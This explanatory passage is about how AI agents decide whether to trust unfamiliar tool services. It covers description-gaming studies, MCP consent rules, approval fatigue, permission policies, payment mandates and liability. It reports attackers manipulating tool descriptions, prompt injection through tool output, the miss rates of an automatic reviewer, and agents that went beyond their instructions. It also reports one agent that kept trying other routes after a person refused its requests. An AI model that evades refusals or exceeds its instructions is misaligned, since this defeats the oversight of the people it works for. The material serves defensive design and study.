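Other work confirms that models can use a history when they have one. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models used past interactions to identify the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of questions. The test in *Trust No Tool* (2026) is closer to a first encounter. A model tries an unfamiliar tool for three turns and then decides whether to take a final action. Harmless and malicious versions of the tool have the same interface, and the scoring gives extra weight to missed attacks.

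### How descriptions influence the choice of tool

Before an agent checks a service, it has to pick one from a list, and the operator's description can influence that choice. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two tools that differed only in their descriptions. When one description had an added sentence that called the tool the most effective for the purpose and said to use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 correctly used that tool in 78% of cases and the one with the original description in 11%. When the added text said the tool was "actively maintained", the figures were 80% and 19%. Claims about famous companies or large numbers of users had smaller effects on GPT-4.1 and almost none on the other model in that test, Qwen2.5-7B.

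Newer models have similar weaknesses. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at a minimum. When two order-placing tools differed only in their names, each model chose whichever was listed first in 92 to 100% of trials.

The format of a tool's inputs had the largest and most consistent effect. When an email tool's "to" field was renamed "recipient_id", the models chose that tool between 1 and 10% of the time, down from about half, perhaps because the new name suggests an account number instead of an email address. The models could also respond to real differences between tools. When a request included sending a copy to a second person and only one tool supported copies, every model chose that tool, even when it appeared second.

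None of these features is evidence of honesty, and an attacker can optimise all of them, which can lower the starting odds that a chosen service is honest. Suppose one service in a hundred is malicious, and its description makes the agent seven times as likely to choose it as any other. The odds that the chosen service is honest are then 99 to 7, or about 14 to 1, instead of 99 to 1. Two passes would raise them to only about 319 to 1, which is too low for the full contract.

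*Know When to Trust the Skill* (2026) notes that standard methods choose the most relevant tool without considering its source, and proposes making trust in the source a separate part of the calculation. The current system only prompts a model to weigh relevance and trust, and doesn't compute the formula. The firm could instead have ordinary software shuffle the list, remove praise from the descriptions and apply the odds threshold, so that a persuasive description can't change the threshold.

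## Which decisions should stay with people

The purchasing agent can't apply the threshold rule until somebody at the firm has decided how much a leak would cost and how large a loss the firm can bear. An employee can settle these questions once for all services or judge each case as it comes up.

| What the employee does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sets policy in advance | Unknown services may receive only redacted contracts, for at most $60 a job | Nobody foresees every case |
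| Approves a new service | Lets the agent install the translation package | The employee has to judge a stranger on limited evidence |
| Approves a single action | Lets the agent send this contract to this translator | There are many requests, often with little context |
| Reviews afterwards | Reads a log of last week's jobs | A contract that has left the firm can't be called back |

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works better for repeated problems than for rare ones. If 10 of 1,000 actions were harmful, an employee who read a random 5% of the log would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one.

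### What MCP asks of client software

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves consent to the client, the program that connects an agent to tool servers. According to the protocol's overview, the software must obtain the user's explicit consent before it calls any tool or exposes the user's data to a server. However, the specification makes "must" binding only when it is written in capital letters, and here it is in lower case.

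Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The client should show which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, and display a tool's inputs before sending them, so the user can spot data that shouldn't be sent. The protocol doesn't prescribe any particular way of asking the user.

Asking the user to approve a tool call is too late if the server does its harm when it starts, as the fake exchange servers did. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore has a stricter rule for clients that install local servers with one click. These clients must show the user the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous, and get approval before running it.

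The command may still give the user very little information, because it often just names a package to run and reveals nothing about the code inside. The user would need to see what the agent has found out about the package, such as its age, its publisher and the results of a sandboxed trial. With a remote server, a prompt shown before the first call still comes after the model has read the tool descriptions.

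### Reasons to ask a person

The firm bears the loss if its agent trusts the wrong service, so it should decide which risks to take. This is a strong argument for letting the firm set the limits, but a weaker one for having someone approve every call the agent makes. People with good reason to be careful may still lack the time or skill to judge each call. The employee who clicks "approve" may not bear the loss either, and some of it may fall on the supplier, who had no say in the decision.

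The firm can also hold an employee, but not a program, responsible for a decision. This is fair only if the employee had a real chance to decide otherwise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there mainly to take the blame. An employee who has to approve hundreds of unexplained commands a day is close to that position.

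People may know things that the agent doesn't. An employee might have heard that a competitor is about to buy the supplier, or that a colleague in another office reads Polish. Users seem to apply such knowledge when the agent's question calls for it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted.

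Finally, a hidden instruction that hijacks a language model will rarely work on a person, but familiar names and plausible explanations can. If the approval prompt contains the service's own description, or a summary by an agent that has already read hostile text, the attacker can influence the employee too. The client should therefore build the prompt from facts it has established itself, such as the destination, the file and the amount. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution. The model that reviews Claude Code's actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output.

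### Approval fatigue

People who see the same permission request again and again tend to develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop reading it.

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates and 33% of Firefox's. They heeded most warnings about malware and phishing, clicking through between 7% and 23% of them. Users may have ignored certificate warnings more often because so many were false alarms. An agent's permission requests have the same problem, since nearly all of them are for harmless actions.

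Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a stake in the result because it sells the automatic reviewer that it compared with the testers. Real users may also be more careful, since the testers were not working on their own projects. But the true refusal rate would have to be much higher for such approvals to offer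 much protection. Even if the testers approved every harmless command, their approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by only 1/0.864, or about 1.16.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a short command that ran a script but not what the script did. Some reports had both problems.

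Many users turn off permission prompts because there are so many. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an earlier Anthropic study found that full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks odd, which is reasonable for code they can restore but would not help with a contract the agent has already sent.

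### Fewer and better questions

Asking people for approval less often could help if too many prompts make them careless, but the questions would also have to be better. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

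The group with rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. The group that approved each action stopped about 20 percentage points more, and the model stopped about 14 points more. Setting the rules also took time, so the group with rules did not reliably save time overall.

The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The experiment involved no real money and no hostile service, but it suggests that a policy made up mostly of "ask" rules adds little protection. The translation firm would do better with a few strict rules, such as never sending bank details to an unknown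 service.

Another approach is to give people better options. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between the agent and its tool servers. Many clients offer only "allow once" or "always allow" for a whole tool, so a user who permits a file search in the sales folder may also have permitted searches of every other folder. ConLeash lets the user allow searches in the sales folder only, and prompts the user again if the agent tries to search elsewhere.

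In tests on 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 calls that exceeded permission. Of 16 people who tried it, 15 preferred it to the usual prompts, though that doesn't show they made better decisions with it. Li and colleagues also assume that the tool servers are not malicious. Their design can stop the purchasing agent from sending an unfamiliar service more than the firm intended, but it can't help anyone decide whether that service is trustworthy.

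*Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and give stronger warnings when it can't. It also found that when one practitioner refused several requests, the agent kept trying to reach the same goal by another route. A refusal should therefore block the outcome, such as sending the contract outside the firm, not just one command.

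In a useful prompt about the contract, the agent would tell the employee that it wants to send the full text, including the supplier's prices, to a translator the firm has never used, and that nobody can take the text back. It would also offer to send a redacted version instead or to pay $5 more for the translation company the firm already knows. An employee can choose between these options without understanding any code.

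### Five criteria

Employees have limited attention, so the firm should save it for decisions where a person adds the most. Five questions help to identify these.

1. Can the firm undo the harm? It can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recover a secret.
2. How large is the possible loss compared with the user's means? A large company may barely notice a loss of $5,000 that would ruin a freelancer.
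3. Does the decision grant new authority? Letting a new program read a folder affects everything it does later, while a call within existing limits affects only one job.
4. Does it involve other people's data or a legal commitment? The supplier has an interest in its prices, and the firm can't accept that risk on the supplier's behalf.
5. Can software check the evidence? A program compares hashes and amounts more reliably than a tired employee, but it can't determine whether the firm wants to renew the contract.

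The table applies them to eight cases. "Agent" means that the agent may go ahead within the firm's policy and technical limits.

| Case | Can the firm undo the harm? | Possible loss | New authority? | Others' data or legal commitment? | Can software check it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public weather service | Yes | Small | No | No | Partly, against a second service | Agent |
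| Try the translation package in a sandbox with invented data | Yes | Small | No | No | Mostly | Agent |
| Pay a new translator $40 | Sometimes | Small | No, if within the spending cap | No | Yes, for the amount | Agent |
| Send the redacted contract to the new translator | No | About $50 | No, if policy allows it | Yes, though less sensitive | Partly | Agent, once a person has approved such disclosures |
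| Send the full contract to the new translator | No | $5,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Person |
| Install the package for regular use | Not always | Large unless confined | Yes | Depends on its access | Partly | Person, before the first start |
| Accept an update to an approved server | Not always | Depends on its access | Only if it wants more access | Depends on its access | Partly, by comparing versions | Agent for routine changes, person for a new host or wider access |
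| Sign the renewal with the supplier's counterpart agent | Rarely | Large | Yes | Yes | Only for figures and dates | Person |

The redacted contract is the hardest case to decide, because its confidentiality clause may allow disclosure to a professional translator but not to an unknown agent. Somebody at the firm should decide once what such clauses permit. The agent can then apply that decision to every contract of the same kind without asking for approval each time.

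Even a weather service could return text containing a hidden instruction, so the agent can use one without a person's approval only if that text can't trigger other tools.

If the agent needs a decision at night and nobody answers, it shouldn't treat silence as approval. It can wait or use the known translation company.

### Payment limits signed in advance

A user who won't be present can still authorise a payment in advance. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with mandates, signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. On 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, Google released a version of AP2 that supports payments in the user's absence. Google also donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards.

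Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase of a translation could go as follows.

1. The purchasing agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate describes what it may buy, for example one legal translation. The payment mandate limits how it may pay, for example up to $60 before Friday.
2. An employee reads these limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model, and signs them. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
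3. The agent finds a translator, which sends a signed offer. The agent then signs two closed mandates for exactly that offer.
4. The translator checks that the offer falls within the checkout limits. The credential provider, the company that supplies the payment details, checks the payment limits. Either can refuse.
5. The agent receives signed receipts, which the firm can use as evidence in a dispute.

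The process is simpler if the employee is present, because the employee sees the final offer and signs the closed mandates directly. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, notes that current payment systems assume a person is present at checkout, and that fraud checks and disputes still require clear evidence of what that person authorised.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists further limits that a user can sign, including a total budget, a range of amounts and a set of allowed payees. A list of payees gives the best protection against strangers, but it rules out any translator the agent hasn't found yet. The firm would have to leave the payee unspecified and rely on the spending cap.

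AP2 also forbids an agent to use an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first attempt was rejected. But this rule depends on the agent following it, and AP2's security model treats the agent as a possible attacker, so the credential provider should also track used mandates. Like any spending cap, a mandate does not keep the contract secret.

### Authority that grows with trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which three researchers at Google DeepMind published in February 2026, proposes a more general approach called graduated authority. Agents that have earned little trust work under strict limits, such as a cap on the value of each transaction and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong reputation work with little intervention. Agents can hold standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects the user can reverse. For critical tasks, they get access only while the task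 lasts, and a person may have to approve that access.

An agent that passes on part of a task would hand over only the permissions needed for that part. If its reputation suddenly fell, software would cancel its access along the whole chain. The proposal is a framework, and the researchers did not test it.

The firm could start the new translator on redacted contracts and later allow it more sensitive ones. Software can tighten the limits automatically, but loosening them gives the translator new authority and more to gain by cheating. A person should therefore decide whether to loosen them, based on better evidence than a run of small jobs that went well.

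### Will agents judge strangers better than people do?

Some would argue that this gives people too large a role, because capable agents will soon judge unknown services better than people do. Agents are already better at some checks. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Adding a human reviewer would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

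Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection with 720 attempts. None succeeded against three recent Claude models with automatic review. But the success rate without review was only 0.09%, and the attackers had designed their attacks for an older model, so the test is weak evidence of how well the current system would resist attacks designed for it.

These tests covered the user's own agent and its commands, not whether a translator would keep a secret. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user can usually tell better than any model whether they agreed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

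*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studies how users make decisions about data access, so that software can make them on the users' behalf. That could work for routine requests, but Li and colleagues object that predicting a user's decision can't guarantee that the software will respect a limit the user considers essential. The decision to trust a new service may also differ from any the user has made before.

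Each policy should have a named person behind it who can change it and stop the agent, because only a person can be accountable. Some people conclude that a person must also approve important actions, however good agents become. But a person can be accountable without approving each call, just as a manager can be accountable for a warehouse without inspecting every parcel. Approving requests without reading them adds no control.

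A person who rarely makes decisions may also become worse at making them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests giving people some tasks that an agent could do, to keep up their skills. It also recommends requiring more effort from reviewers, such as a written reason, when a case is uncertain or unexpected. At the translation firm, an employee could occasionally choose a translator without seeing the agent's recommendation and then compare the two choices, which would also test the agent.

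### Who is liable when an agent trusts wrongly

If the purchasing agent sends the contract to a dishonest translator, the supplier will probably claim against the firm, which promised to keep the contract confidential. The firm is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. American agency law generally treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

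Most American states have adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its terms. This is another reason to have a person sign the renewal, or at least to deny the agent any authority to sign.

The firm could try to recover its loss from the translator's operator, if it can find the operator and prove the leak. A claim against the purchasing agent's supplier would depend mainly on the firm's contract with that supplier, and software companies commonly limit their liability. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate only individuals. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

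Several legal questions remain unsettled, including what happens when an attacker tricks an agent into a deal. A party that deceives the other usually can't enforce the contract, but the deception may have come from a third party, through text that neither side noticed. Courts also sometimes ask what a party knew when it made a contract, which is hard to establish if only programs took part. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. The programmer of a simple trading program can foresee much of what it will do, but nobody can foresee as well what a language model will agree to.

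It is also unclear what counts as reasonable care. No established standard specifies which checks an agent should run on an unknown service, or whether an employee's click is enough when experiments show that people click through dangerous requests. For payments, American rules limit what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers, but generally not when they gave account access to someone who misused it. How this applies to a hijacked agent is uncertain. An AP2 mandate would show what the user had authorised, but AP2 leaves others to resolve disputes.

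*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes settling some of this by contract, using "liability firebreaks". At agreed points in a chain of agents, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the start for new authority. If the translation agent wanted to use another company's model, its operator would have to answer for that company's conduct or get the firm's permission first. The firm would then know whom to sue, but it could recover only as much as the operator was able to pay.
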